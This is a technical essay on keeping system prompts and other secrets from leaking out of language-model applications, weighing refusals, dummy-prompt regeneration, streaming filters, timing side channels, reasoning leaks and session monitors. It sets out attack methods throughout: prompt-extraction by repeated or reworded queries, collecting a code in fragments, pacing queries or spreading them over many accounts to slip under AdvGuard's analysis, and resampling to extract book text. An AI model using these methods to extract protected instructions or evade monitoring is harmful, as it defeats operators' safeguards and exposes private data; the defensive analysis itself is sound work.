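### Deciding without consulting the secret

Long before language models, database researchers encountered the problem that a refusal can itself reveal information. Some databases answer questions about groups, such as the total of several salaries, while keeping each person's salary secret. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* describe an "auditor", a program that checks whether a new answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a protected value. If it would, the database refuses to answer.

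Suppose three employees earn £150,000 in total, and a user who knows this asks for the highest salary. If it is more than £50,000, the answer doesn't reveal who earns it, so a simple auditor allows the question. If it is exactly £50,000, all three must earn the same amount, so the auditor refuses. But a user who knows the auditor's rule can work out from the refusal that each employee earns £50,000.

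*Simulatable Auditing*, a 2005 paper by Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, proposes an auditor that decides whether to refuse a question by using only the earlier questions, the answers already given and the new question. The user has the same information and could run the same procedure, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In the salary example, the auditor would have to refuse the question about the highest salary whatever the employees earned, because equal salaries are always possible given the total. It therefore refuses many questions that it could safely have answered.

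*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* also starts from the observation that refusals can disclose data. It proposes an auditor designed to refuse without disclosing data when users ask a mixture of questions about totals, highest and lowest values, and other statistics.

A simulatable version of the email assistant would treat every question about word limits the same way, whatever the real limit was. It could refuse to repeat any sentence that states a limit, or send all such questions to the dummy prompt. An attacker who tried every number from 20 to 200 would see no difference at the real limit. The assistant would still reveal that word limits are a sensitive subject, and a customer might get an unhelpful answer to an innocent question about length.

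To meet the strict definition, the application has to choose the dummy prompt before the model drafts anything from the real one. Flagging every draft that mentions a limit wouldn't meet it, even if the detector never looked up the true number. An attacker could use a conditional request to make the model mention a limit only when the true limit was above 110, and the detector's decision would then depend on the secret through the draft.

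This conflicts with the main reason for checking drafts, which is that harmless-looking questions can produce leaks. An application that checks only questions will miss some of those leaks, but reacting to drafts can itself reveal information. An operator could use fixed treatment for the subjects that matter most and a draft detector for everything else, though the detector could still act as an oracle.

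### Refusing or lying

Another branch of database research, controlled query evaluation, compares refusals with false answers. A program called a censor decides how to answer. Biskup and Weibert study a censor that can only refuse, and they assume that the user knows what the database protects and how the censor works. In one of their examples, the user must never become certain that a particular person has AIDS.

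If the censor refused only when the true answer was "yes", every refusal would reveal the diagnosis, so it also has to refuse when the answer is "no". A censor that is allowed to lie could instead always say "no". The user would then learn nothing about the diagnosis, because the answer would always be the same.

But a censor that lies must keep its lies consistent. Suppose a patient has one of two protected illnesses and the censor denies each of them separately. If the user then asks whether the patient has at least one of the two, a truthful "yes" would contradict the earlier answers. The censor must therefore lie again, so it needs a record of what it has already said. Methods that combine lies and refusals can sometimes answer more questions truthfully than methods that use only one. Bonatti, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over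 ontologies*, study how to tell users more while preserving confidentiality in databases that include formal descriptions of how concepts are related.

Regeneration with a dummy prompt often amounts to lying without such a record. The model gives a false answer about the product because it has never seen the true one, not because it is trying to deceive anyone. The method doesn't check that answer against earlier replies or what the assistant will do next. A database censor can use logic to work out what its answers imply, but no program can do this reliably for everything a language model might write.

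The assistant's behaviour can also expose a false answer. If it says emails can be any length and then cuts a requested 300-word email to 98 words, the customer knows something is wrong. To keep up the lie, the operator would have to let the assistant write longer emails, which defeats the purpose of the word limit.

False answers can protect a secret in a way refusals don't, because an attacker who is refused knows to keep trying. An attacker may accept a plausible false answer, or have to work out which of several answers is true. But false answers also mislead customers who had no interest in the secret. Someone might pay for the email assistant because it claimed to write long letters. The harm would be greater with an assistant that explains refund rules or medical appointments, because a customer may act on a wrong answer before noticing any contradiction.

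If a false answer about a subject could do harm, an operator can give the same honest refusal to every question about it, whether or not the draft would have leaked. The email assistant could always reply that it doesn't discuss its instructions, including any length limits. The attacker would learn nothing about the number from that reply, and the customer would know to look elsewhere.

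## What can escape before or outside the final answer?

A check on the finished answer can protect only what the application hasn't sent yet. Many chat products stream the answer, displaying words as the model writes them, so part of a leak may be on the user's screen before the detector flags it. The user can also see how long the answer took. Some products also show the model's reasoning, or let the model run searches and send messages before it answers.

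### Withdrawn answers

In January 2025, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek saw answers appear and then vanish. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot wrote paragraphs about human rights violations in Xinjiang, then replaced them with a stock message suggesting another topic. PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) quotes a partial answer to another user's question about the famous picture of a man in front of tanks. The answer gave the picture's name and date, and broke off after the word "Tiananmen".

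People have kept answers that were later deleted from the screen. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes a screen recording in which an answer disappears. Journalists at the German broadcaster DW quoted an answer about Taiwan's status that DeepSeek had deleted within seconds. A program that receives the stream directly can save every word as it arrives, even if the words later disappear from the web page.

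DeepSeek was censoring political subjects rather than guarding a secret, but a leak detector that deletes text after displaying it would fail the same way. The timing of the deletion can also show what triggered it. According to *Controlling information in the age of AI*, DeepSeek listed several Chinese Nobel laureates, but the whole list vanished as the letters "Liu", the start of Liu Xiaobo's name, began to appear. A detector that did this with an access code would show an attacker where the code begins.

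### Holding text back

The safest approach is to show nothing until the detector has checked the whole answer. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, the user waits six seconds for a 300-token email.

An application can instead check the partial answer repeatedly while the user reads it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (*From Judgment to Interference*, 2025) trained a monitor that classifies each token as the model writes it and stops the answer after counting enough harmful tokens. The monitor needed to see an average of 18% of a response to classify it about as accurately as detectors that process the whole text. It needed special training to work on partial answers. When Li and colleagues applied a 7-billion-parameter detector for complete answers to partial ones, the share of harmless responses it flagged rose from about 7% to 37%.

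Stopping a reply 18% of the way through works better for harmful instructions than for secrets. Instructions for a crime may take several paragraphs, so the user doesn't see most of them. But the first 18% of a 70-word reply is about 13 words, which is enough to reveal the whole six-word rule "Keep every email under 100 words."

A detector could also try to predict a leak. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes StreamGuard, which estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer would be. A small version missed 3.5% of cases in streaming tests. Those tests also used general safety benchmarks, so they don't show whether StreamGuard could predict from "My instructions limit me to" that the answer is about to reveal a number.

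Between these extremes, the application can hold back a short buffer of the most recent tokens. This works well with an exact search for a fixed string. If the buffer is at least as long as the access code, the code's first character is still in the buffer when the last one arrives, so the application can discard the whole code. No fixed buffer length is enough for a paraphrase, or for a code that the model spreads across several sentences.

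*Sanitize Your Responses* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that buffers tokens before showing them to the user and repairs leaks in the middle of the answer. A small classifier checks the model's internal activity at every token. If the average over the last few tokens looks like a privacy leak, the system stops the model and deletes the buffered tokens. It then adds a prompt that quotes the interrupted answer, and has the model continue from the words the user has already seen.

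For most of the four models tested, the classifier reacted within ten tokens. On requests for private examples in the prompt, the average score for overlap with the private text fell from 48.3 to 7.9 out of 100. But Fu and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on different samples from the same collections, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar leaks. The secret also stays in the context during the repair. The repair prompt suggests that the model use filler words such as "uh" or "hmm" to show that it has reconsidered, and an attacker can infer from them that the system caught something.

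### Switching prompts in mid-answer

Jiang and colleagues propose switching a streamed answer to the dummy prompt as soon as PromptKeeper detects a leak, but they report no experiment on this.

The detector may react too late. In the invented example used earlier, it flags text whose average log-likelihood is above −0.63. If a reply opens with 20 ordinary tokens averaging −0.85, then states the word limit in ten tokens averaging −0.30, the running average is about −0.67, so the user has read the limit and the detector hasn't reacted. The average would pass the threshold only if the reply spent 14 such tokens on the limit.

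Jiang and colleagues suggest a slightly stricter setting for partial answers. With a target miss rate of 1%, the detector in this example would flag the leak after four of the ten tokens, perhaps before the number appears. But at that setting, it also flags 43% of clean drafts when it checks each once, and repeated checks create more chances for false alarms.

They also say that the method keeps its guarantee on the miss rate. That guarantee concerns whether the detector ever flags a leaking draft, so a flag that comes one word after the limit counts as a success even though the user already has the number.

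Even an early switch leaves some of the original answer on the screen. If the user has read "I keep every email under", the model with the dummy prompt has to finish the sentence, and might write "200 words". The number is wrong, but the user has learned that a limit exists. To hide this too, the application must hold back the whole sentence.

### What the delay reveals

Sun, Schuster and Shmatikov (2020), in *De-Anonymizing Text by Fingerprinting Language Generation*, found a loop in popular software for running language models that repeated more times for some texts than for others. Programmers who handle secrets try to avoid such loops because the running time can reveal the secret. At each step, the number of repetitions depended on how many next words were plausible according to the model. A spying program on the same computer could measure these counts while someone typed with an autocomplete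 assistant. For many long texts, the series of counts was distinctive enough to match the typing to an anonymous post.

A chatbot user has no such access to the company's computers but can time the reply. Regeneration is a much slower loop because each repetition writes a whole answer. If the application normally responds in six seconds but takes twelve after the detector flags a draft, the delay suggests a detected leak even when the replacement text reveals nothing. Busy servers and differences in answer length make this signal less reliable. PromptKeeper's published comparison of refusal and regeneration covers only the text the user reads.

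Awan and Rao (2021), in *Privacy-Aware Rejection Sampling*, worked out how much such delays can reveal in a related setting. Rejection sampling is a statistical method that draws a random candidate, accepts it with a certain probability, and tries again until it accepts one. If each candidate has probability p of acceptance, the probability of finishing on attempt k is

P(T = k) = (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ p.

When an application resamples until a draft passes its detector, the number of attempts depends on the share of drafts that pass. If that share depends on private data, so does the number of attempts.

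In an invented example, an email assistant resamples in this way, and an attacker has found a query for which 20% of drafts pass if the word limit is above 110 and 90% pass if it is 110 or lower. Before sending the query, the attacker considers both possibilities equally likely.

| Attempts needed | Probability if the limit is above 110 | Probability if it is 110 or lower | Attacker's new estimate that it is above 110 |
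|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 2 | 16% | 9% | 64% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 0.9% | 93% |

The attacker learns this without reading the answer. Each further attempt multiplies the odds that the limit is above 110 by a factor of eight (0.8 / 0.1), and the odds can grow without bound.

Awan and Rao use differential privacy to measure privacy. In its strict form, no outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely with one database as with another that differs in one person's record. They prove that revealing the number of attempts breaks this rule for every finite ε unless the acceptance probability is the same for both databases. A looser version that tolerates a small probability δ of exceeding the limit can still hold.

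Running several attempts at once shortens the wait, but its length still reveals something about the limit. If the assistant wrote three drafts at a time, it would need a second round 51% of the time when the limit was above 110, and only 0.1% of the time otherwise. A second round would be rare for most limits, but when it happened, it would almost reveal that the limit was above 110.

### Making the delay independent of the secret

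Awan and Rao propose three remedies, all of which slow the fast cases down to match the slow ones.

**A fixed number of attempts.** The program always makes N attempts and publishes the first accepted candidate. To keep the probability of complete failure below δ, it needs

N = log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − p_min)),

where p_min is the lowest acceptance probability for any possible data. With p_min = 20% and δ = 1%, the email assistant would have to write 21 drafts for every answer. Without the remedy it would need an average of five drafts in the slow case and 1.1 in the fast one. The drafts can run in parallel, so the cost is mostly computing power. Three drafts would be far too few, because all of them would fail 51% of the time in the slow case, and the fallback message would become the new signal.

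With a random extra wait, the program stops at the first accepted candidate but sometimes delays publishing it. In the fast case, the assistant would send its answer at once with probability 0.2 / 0.9, or 22%, and otherwise wait for a random number of further rounds, five on average. The total wait would then follow the 20%, 16%, 12.8% pattern in both cases, and the attacker's estimate would stay at 50%. This saves computing power but not the user's time. The program must also know the exact acceptance probability for the current data, which an operator would have to estimate for every new query, probably by generating many drafts.

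**A second acceptance test.** The program keeps the first candidate that passes the ordinary test, but waits to publish it until some candidate also passes a stricter test. The designer chooses the stricter test so that its chance of success is the same for all possible data. This requires upper and lower bounds on the distribution the program samples from. Awan and Rao derive such bounds for several statistical methods, but an operator has no obvious way to get them for a language model and its detector.

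The analysis also assumes that all attempts take equally long, but a model generates a refusal in less time than a full email. An application therefore has to hide the length of discarded drafts as well as their number.

With a dummy prompt the problem is smaller, because the application needs at most one replacement. For every request, it could generate the original answer and the replacement at the same time, wait until a fixed deadline, and send whichever one the detector selects. The delay would no longer depend on the detector's decision, as long as both answers were always ready in time. The operator would pay for two answers to every question, and every user would wait as long as the slowest request takes.

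### Visible reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show users this reasoning or a summary of it. A detector that checks only the answer will miss leaks in either one.

*Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) tested models with instructions such as keeping a story secret from anyone who doesn't give a password. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed the protected information in its answers to people without the password, but it often revealed the password in the reasoning summaries that Google's interface supplied with the answers.

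*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) measured how often models leaked protected personal records in their reasoning but not in their answers. Across four families of models, this happened in between 3% and 49% of complete replies. With Qwen3 8B, switching reasoning on reduced leaks in the answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then leaked in the reasoning, the answer or both. An operator who measured only the answers would wrongly conclude that reasoning had improved privacy. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its answers, but half of its replies exposed them when the reasoning was included.

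In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference, since a model that has to reason about private data tends to write it down. The researchers examined 200 leaks and concluded that leaks in answers don't simply follow from leaks in reasoning, so removing private data from the reasoning wouldn't necessarily keep it out of the answer.

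The simplest protection is to hide the reasoning from users. An operator can also run the detector on it, but an exact search would miss some leaks in the reasoning, because most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records. A better detector would catch more of them, but if the application replaced every reply whose reasoning contained a leak, it would replace half of Olmo 3.1 32B Think's replies in this test, even though most of those replies had clean answers.

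### Tool calls

An agent (a model that can use tools) may search the web, query a database or send an email before it writes its final answer. If it puts a customer's address in a web search, the search company receives the address even if the detector later blocks the answer. Regeneration can make this worse by repeating the search or sending the email again.

A check on tool calls must therefore run before each call and account for the recipient, since a delivery company may need the address but a search company doesn't.

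Checking individual pieces of data isn't always enough either. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested four models on 1,000 tasks in which an agent could combine fragments of information from several tools into a sensitive conclusion. The final responses leaked such conclusions in 89.4% of cases with reasoning off and 81.4% with it on, and some conclusions appeared only in the reasoning. These figures don't count what the agents sent to the tools. They suggest that a detector looking for known private strings would miss many of these leaks, because the sensitive conclusion may not exist until the agent draws it.

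### Memory and logs

If an application saves rejected drafts in the conversation history, the model can repeat them later.

Fu and colleagues tested how easily models repeat what is in a conversation. One user entered several people's credit-card numbers, and another user in the same conversation asked for them. Although the system prompt labeled the numbers private, the four models revealed between 11% and 49% of them without further protection. An additional instruction to refuse such requests nearly eliminated the leaks in three models, but Llama 3.1 still revealed 48%. With the mid-answer repair, no model revealed more than 3%.

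Checking each new answer can catch a secret that comes back from memory in this way, if the detector can still recognize it. The detector is likely to recognize the operator's own prompt, but less likely to recognize a customer record that the application fetched once, a week earlier. Saving only the answer that the user received is safer.

Checking the answer shown to the user does not protect secrets stored in logs. Developers need examples of flagged drafts to find false alarms, but a log of those drafts may also contain the application's secrets, and employees and outside monitoring companies may be able to read it. An operator can record that a draft was flagged, when, and by which rule, and keep the text itself only briefly and under tighter access.

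## What happens when an attacker asks many times?

An application that resamples keeps generating drafts until one passes the detector. An attacker can do much the same by sending a question repeatedly and reading every answer. Both kinds of repetition give a leak more chances to get through, and they compound because each query can trigger several drafts.

### Repeated drafts inside the application

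Suppose a query makes the email assistant's draft leak with probability d, and the detector misses a leaking draft with probability m. Assume for the moment that the drafts are independent and that the detector never flags a clean one. For each draft, the application

- releases a clean answer with probability 1 − d,
- releases an undetected leak with probability dm, or
- discards the draft with probability d(1 − m).

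A discarded draft only leads to another attempt. If the application resamples without limit, it ends up releasing either a clean answer or an undetected leak, and the probability of a leak is

P(leak) = dm / (dm + 1 − d).

For a strong attack query (d = 0.9) and a miss rate of 5%, the probability of a leak with regeneration is 0.045 / 0.145, or 31%. An application that instead blocks flagged drafts, or replaces them with an answer generated without the secret, leaks only if the detector misses a leak in the first draft, which happens 4.5% of the time.

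An application that resamples but abstains after three drafts falls in between. It writes each further draft only if the detector has caught all the earlier ones, so the probability of a leak is

dm(1 + f + f²), where f = d(1 − m) = 0.855,

which comes to 11.6%. This application would also return no answer 62.5% of the time.

The difference between the methods depends heavily on how often the query produces a leak. The miss rate is 5% throughout this table.

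| Share of drafts that leak (d) | Block, or replace without the secret | Resample, abstain after three drafts | Resample without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 31% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 14.0% | 83% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 100% |

Resampling is almost as safe as blocking for a question that rarely causes a leak. If every draft leaks, a draft passes only when the detector misses the leak, so unlimited resampling always ends in a leak, after 20 drafts on average. An operator who tested resampling on ordinary customers' questions would see results like those in the top row, but a competent attacker would look for queries like those at the bottom.

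False alarms make resampling worse, because the detector rejects some clean drafts that would have ended the process. A false alarm rate of 20% raises the 31% to 36%.

Resampling also favours the kind of leak the detector is worst at finding. Suppose 90% of leaking drafts quote the word limit and the detector catches all of them, while the other 10% paraphrase it and the detector misses half. The overall miss rate is still 5%, but every leak that reaches the user is a paraphrase. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, warn of a similar effect in safety testing, where choosing among many responses can amplify the errors of the program that judges them. They recommend validating the whole selection procedure. An operator who resamples should therefore measure how often released answers leak, since a low miss rate on single drafts can be misleading.

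### Repeated queries from the user

Generating replacements without the secret removes the first problem but does nothing about a user who simply asks again. If each query leaks with probability s, independently of the others, then all T queries fail with probability (1 − s)ᵀ, and the attacker gets at least one leak with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵀ.

At s = 4.5%, an attacker who sends 50 queries has about a 90% chance of at least one disclosure. Seven queries would give the same chance against unlimited resampling, and 19 would against an application that abstains after three drafts. The choice of replacement method therefore adds a few dozen queries, which a program can send in minutes.

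To keep the risk over 50 queries below 1%, the operator would need to reduce s to about 0.02%. With the same attack query, the detector could then miss at most one in about 4,500 leaking drafts.

The attacker also has to recognise the leak. Out of 50 queries to an application that blocks flagged drafts, the attacker would expect about 43 refusals, five clean answers and two leaks, which leaves only seven answers to read. If the application instead regenerates flagged drafts using a dummy prompt, the 43 refusals become plausible answers about email length, and the true limit appears in only two of 50 answers. This makes the leak harder to spot, but the attacker can easily confirm an access code by trying it, or a word limit by asking for a longer email.

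### An amplification attack on image generators

In *VA3* (short for "virtually assured amplification attack"), Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2023) used this reasoning to attack a copyright protection for image generators. (They are not the Li and colleagues who built the streaming monitor.) The protection rejects images that look too much like a protected work, and it limits the probability that any single image infringes. The attacker requests many images and keeps the one closest to the target.

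Their theorem states that, for any ε between 0 and 1, the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of attempts T satisfies

T > log ε / log(1 − σ),

where σ is a positive lower bound on the chance of success at every attempt. In their example, σ is 1%, and about 459 attempts raise the chance of success to 99%.

The researchers tested the attack on versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, that they had trained further on two collections of images. In each collection, five copyrighted images were the targets. The attacker used either the target's original caption or a prompt that a program had optimised to get past the protection. The table shows how often the attack produced an infringing image.

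| Collection and number of attempts | Prompt | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon pictures, 100 attempts | Caption | 0.40% | 13.64% |
| Pokémon pictures, 100 attempts | Optimised | 8.52% | 77.36% |
| LAION-mi, 500 attempts | Caption | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LAION-mi, 500 attempts | Optimised | 2.64% | 56.12% |

These results are for strict settings, at which the protection accepted only 5% of the Pokémon images and 10% of the LAION-mi images. Li and colleagues used a similarity score to decide which images counted as infringing, since no agreed test exists. They also asked five graduate students to judge images for one target in each collection. The students labelled 0.6% and 0.4% of the single-attempt images as infringing, compared with 83.0% and 42.4% of the images from repeated attempts. That comparison overstates the effect of repetition, because the repeated attempts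 also used better prompts.

The attacker needed full access to the unprotected models to optimise the prompts, and a customer of a commercial service wouldn't have that access. However, in a smaller test, prompts optimised on one version of Stable Diffusion also worked better than captions on the next version.

### When the attempts aren't independent

The formula with T queries assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success. The VA3 theorem instead requires that chance to stay above σ even after every earlier attempt has failed. Li and colleagues stress that a positive chance at each attempt, considered separately, is not enough. Suppose the email assistant saves its first answer to a question and returns it every time. Each of 50 answers, taken alone, has a 4.5% chance of containing the leak, but the chance that at least one of them contains it is also 4.5%,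 because they are all the same answer.

Their own results depart less sharply from independence. At 8.52% per attempt, 100 independent attempts should succeed more than 99.9% of the time, but the measured figure was 77.36%. This is most likely because 8.52% is an average over five target images, some much harder to reproduce than others. In the LAION-mi collection, the optimised prompts almost never worked on two of the five images at strict settings, however often the attacker tried. Success on only the other three would give about 60%, close to the 56.12% in the table. The captions on the same collection failed all 500 times because repetition can't help when the chance of success is zero.

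An average leak rate over many secrets or queries can therefore overstate how much repetition helps an attacker. This should not reassure operators much, because an attacker who finds a query with a high leak rate will use that query.

Attackers also learn from failure, which raises their chances above what the formula predicts. One version of VA3 tries several prompts and then mostly uses whichever has worked best so far, which gave steadier results across the target images. A person can adapt further, for example by asking for a password spelled backwards once a filter starts blocking the normal spelling.

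### Repeated attempts on text systems

Repetition is a risk for text too. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, word for word and without any trick to get around its safety training. When the model answered each request once, three evaluators each counted zero successes. When it answered each request 100 times, a program that looked for refusal phrases found at least one success for all 50 requests, and a stricter evaluator based on a language model found at least one for half of them. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent or off topic, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The experiment measured harmful answers rather than leaks, but it shows that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing when it draws its words at random.

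Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so at once. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers kept resending the request with random changes to its spelling, capitalization and word order until one answer matched at least 60% of the next short passage. For the first Harry Potter novel, this took 258 attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1.

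If these single runs are typical, each attempt on GPT-4.1 had roughly a 0.02% chance of succeeding. At that rate, 50 queries would carry a risk of only about 1%, but the researchers succeeded by sending about 5,000.

Pfister, a researcher at the security company Lakera, worked with Volhejn and other colleagues on *Gandalf the Red* (2025), which analysed 279,675 prompts from a game in which people try to make a model reveal a password. About 15,000 people played during the study, sending an average of eight prompts per level. The hardest level combined a check for forbidden strings, a language model as judge and a detailed instruction against disclosure. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached that level beat it, depending on the type of application.

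Those players were a selected group, because they had already beaten each of the three defences separately. They could also give up at any time, so the figures don't measure what a determined attacker would achieve. Even the lowest success rate would be a problem for a popular product. If 100 such people tried independently, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time, and that person could publish the secret. The game gave a fixed refusal when a check caught something, so its results don't measure how well players would do against regeneration.

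### Collecting fragments

An attacker can also succeed without receiving any answer that the detector should flag. For example, an attacker can ask for a 16-character access code two characters at a time. An exact search for the code finds nothing in any of the eight answers, but together they contain the whole code. The output2prompt attack similarly reconstructs a system prompt from answers to innocent questions.

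After the first passage in the book experiment, Ahmed and colleagues repeatedly asked each model to continue, giving it no further text from the book, and joined the answers together. They report that keeping each answer short was important for getting past output filters. To measure the result, they counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly, and divided the total by the length of the book.

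| System | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The table shows the best run for each system, with different settings, so it isn't a fair ranking of the four. The researchers tried 13 books, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the book, but they recovered nearly all of four books from Claude, two of them still in copyright.

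BloomScrub guarantees that no answer contains a long quote from a protected document, but an attacker could still assemble a full passage from short quotes in many answers. With a threshold of 50 characters, for example, each answer could contain a 40-character quote without violating the guarantee.

To catch text leaked in fragments, an application has to keep a record of what it has already sent. It could mark the parts of the protected text that have appeared in earlier answers to the same user and treat the next answer as a leak once the total passes a limit. This should work fairly well for prose, where a run of five or six words rarely appears by accident. It would work poorly for an access code, because pairs of letters from the code often appear in ordinary emails. Replacing the code regularly protects it better, because any fragments an attacker has collected become useless. An operator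 can't easily replace the instructions that define the product.

### Running up the operator's costs

Some queries can harm an operator without extracting anything. The application generates another response each time the detector flags a draft, so someone who finds a query that reliably triggers the detector can repeatedly make the application do extra work. If that customer pays a flat fee, or nothing, the operator pays for the extra work, and other customers may wait longer.

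With a dummy prompt, each query needs at most two answers, so an attacker can at most double the cost of a request. Unlimited resampling is much more exposed. The average number of drafts per query is

1 / (1 − d + dm),

or about seven for d = 0.9 and m = 0.05. If every draft leaks, the average is 20, and improving the detector to a miss rate of 1% raises it to 100. With a perfect detector, the application would never stop. Any system that resamples therefore needs a limit, and the limit should cover the length of the drafts as well as their number, because an attacker can ask for very long answers.

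If an operator charges users for the extra generation they cause, users who can see the charge can tell from their bill or remaining allowance which answers the application replaced. Charging every request at the same rate avoids this, but ordinary customers then share the cost.

### Limiting queries

A query limit reduces T in the formula. At a risk of 4.5% per query, an attacker limited to ten queries a day would still have a 37% chance of success on the first day and a 90% chance by the end of the fifth. Limits that reset mostly delay disclosure, which is useful only if the operator acts in that time, such as by changing the secret or examining suspicious accounts. Query limits also restrict honest customers, who may want more than ten emails a day.

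A limit on flagged answers is more precise. Pfister and colleagues calculated that if their application had ended each session after three flags, the combined defence would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past all the individual checks. This is because those players had usually set off a check several times before succeeding.

In the running example, a three-flag limit cuts an attacker's chance of seeing a leak from 90% over 50 queries to 14% before the session ends. But if the detector flags 20% of clean drafts, a customer who sends ten messages has a 32% chance of reaching the limit and losing the session. With a false alarm rate of 1%, that chance falls to about 0.01%. A limit on flags therefore removes one attraction of regeneration, which is that an operator can tolerate many false alarms.

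If the application ends the session, the attacker also learns that the detector has caught several drafts, which replacing them silently was meant to hide. The application could instead switch the rest of the session to the dummy prompt without announcing it. But an honest customer whose session was switched would get generic answers with no explanation, and might find that more annoying than an error message.

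### Giving the same answer every time

If an application saves its answer to a question and returns that answer whenever the same user repeats the question, the risk of a leak from one wording stays at 4.5% no matter how often the attacker sends it.

Saving only the replacements for flagged drafts would limit the risk almost as well. Each repeat would end in a leak with probability 4.5%, in a permanent replacement with probability 85.5%, or in a clean answer that leaves the attacker free to try again. The attacker's total chance of getting a leak with one wording would be 0.045 / 0.9, or 5%, which is the miss rate. However, flagged questions would be easy to spot, because their answers would never change while answers to other questions would vary as usual. Saving every answer would avoid this, but customers would lose the "regenerate" button, or it would do nothing.

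The greater weakness is that the attacker can reword the question. Fifty wordings produce fifty new drafts, and the risk rises back towards 90% if each wording works equally well. The application could give the same answer to questions with similar meanings, but a customer who asked for a note declining Anna's invitation might then receive the earlier note declining Ben's. Reusing answers across accounts would be worse, because it could reveal one customer's requests to another.

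### Monitoring the whole session

AdvGuard, the session monitor that Nayan and colleagues published in October 2026, screens queries individually and also analyzes related queries. In three tests that included everyday conversations, the screening alone caught 69% of the attack queries, and the full system caught 100%.

AdvGuard and several other defences were also tested against two attackers that adapt to the responses they get. One was PLeak, the automatic search also used in LeakBench, and the other was LeakAgent, a system trained by trial and error to extract private information. The target models were GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. In the table, "full prompt" is the share of attacks whose result contained the whole system prompt, and "overlap" is a score from 0 to 1 for shared wording. The ranges cover the four models.

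| Defence | PLeak, full prompt | PLeak, overlap | LeakAgent, full prompt | LeakAgent, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74–0.97 | 0.91–0.98 | 0.85–0.98 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Output filter | 0.09–0.29 | 0.47–0.66 | 0.09–0.33 | 0.34–0.66 |
| PromptKeeper | 0.00–0.01 | 0.12–0.28 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.14–0.37 |
| AdvGuard | 0.01–0.02 | 0.12–0.30 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.14–0.52 |

PromptKeeper did at least as well as AdvGuard overall. It leaked the full prompt less often in seven of the eight combinations of attacker and model, although AdvGuard had less overlap in some of them. Only the weaker defences leaked consistently more than AdvGuard, although Nayan and colleagues describe consistently lower leakage as one of its main advantages. AdvGuard's real advantage is that it needs no access to the system prompt, the drafts or the token probabilities.

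This is the most direct evidence that regeneration can withstand an attacker who keeps adjusting. But like the metrics in the earlier tests, these scores barely change when a single fact leaks, and the comparison leaves out the harmless answers that PromptKeeper would have replaced.

AdvGuard blocks queries before the model writes anything, so its refusals can't confirm a guess about the secret the way a refused draft can. Blocked queries also don't trigger regeneration, and the check adds only 33 milliseconds on average.

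AdvGuard's main weakness is that it analyses a group of related queries only once 30 of them have passed the first screening. If each of those 30 has a 4.5% chance of leaking, as in the running example, the attacker has a 75% chance of at least one leak before the analysis begins. The monitor also clears its memory at intervals. If it does so every 24 hours, an attacker could send 25 related queries a day without ever triggering the analysis. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions, thinly spread attacks and heavily disguised queries may escape detection. They tested only English queries.

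Running AdvGuard together with regeneration looks sensible, because the draft detector would cover the early queries and AdvGuard would limit how many more the attacker could send. Nayan and colleagues compared the two methods but didn't combine them.

### Spreading the attack over many accounts

Query limits, saved answers and session monitors all depend on knowing which queries come from the same person. Nayan and colleagues do not test attackers who use several accounts. They argue that splitting an attack across accounts would take more queries and make it harder to combine what the queries reveal.

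That may be true of an automated search that needs a long unbroken conversation, but it isn't true of plain repetition, where 50 accounts sending one query each have the same 90% chance as one account sending 50. The attacker can also combine fragments from different accounts just as easily, because they read all the answers. Under the three-flag limit, 15 accounts would be enough to reach 90%.

Attackers can create accounts on a large scale. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) cites a disclosure by Anthropic about a campaign to copy the abilities of its Claude models, which involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. The campaign wasn't seeking a hidden prompt, and few system prompts would justify that much effort, but extracting one would take far fewer accounts.

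An operator can make accounts harder to open by requiring a payment card or a verified phone number, and can look for the same unusual questions across accounts. Comparing customers' queries brings back the privacy problem that Debenedetti and colleagues found in shared query filters. The comparison also won't catch an attacker whose queries resemble a new customer's questions about what the product can do.

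## What can be proved about regeneration?

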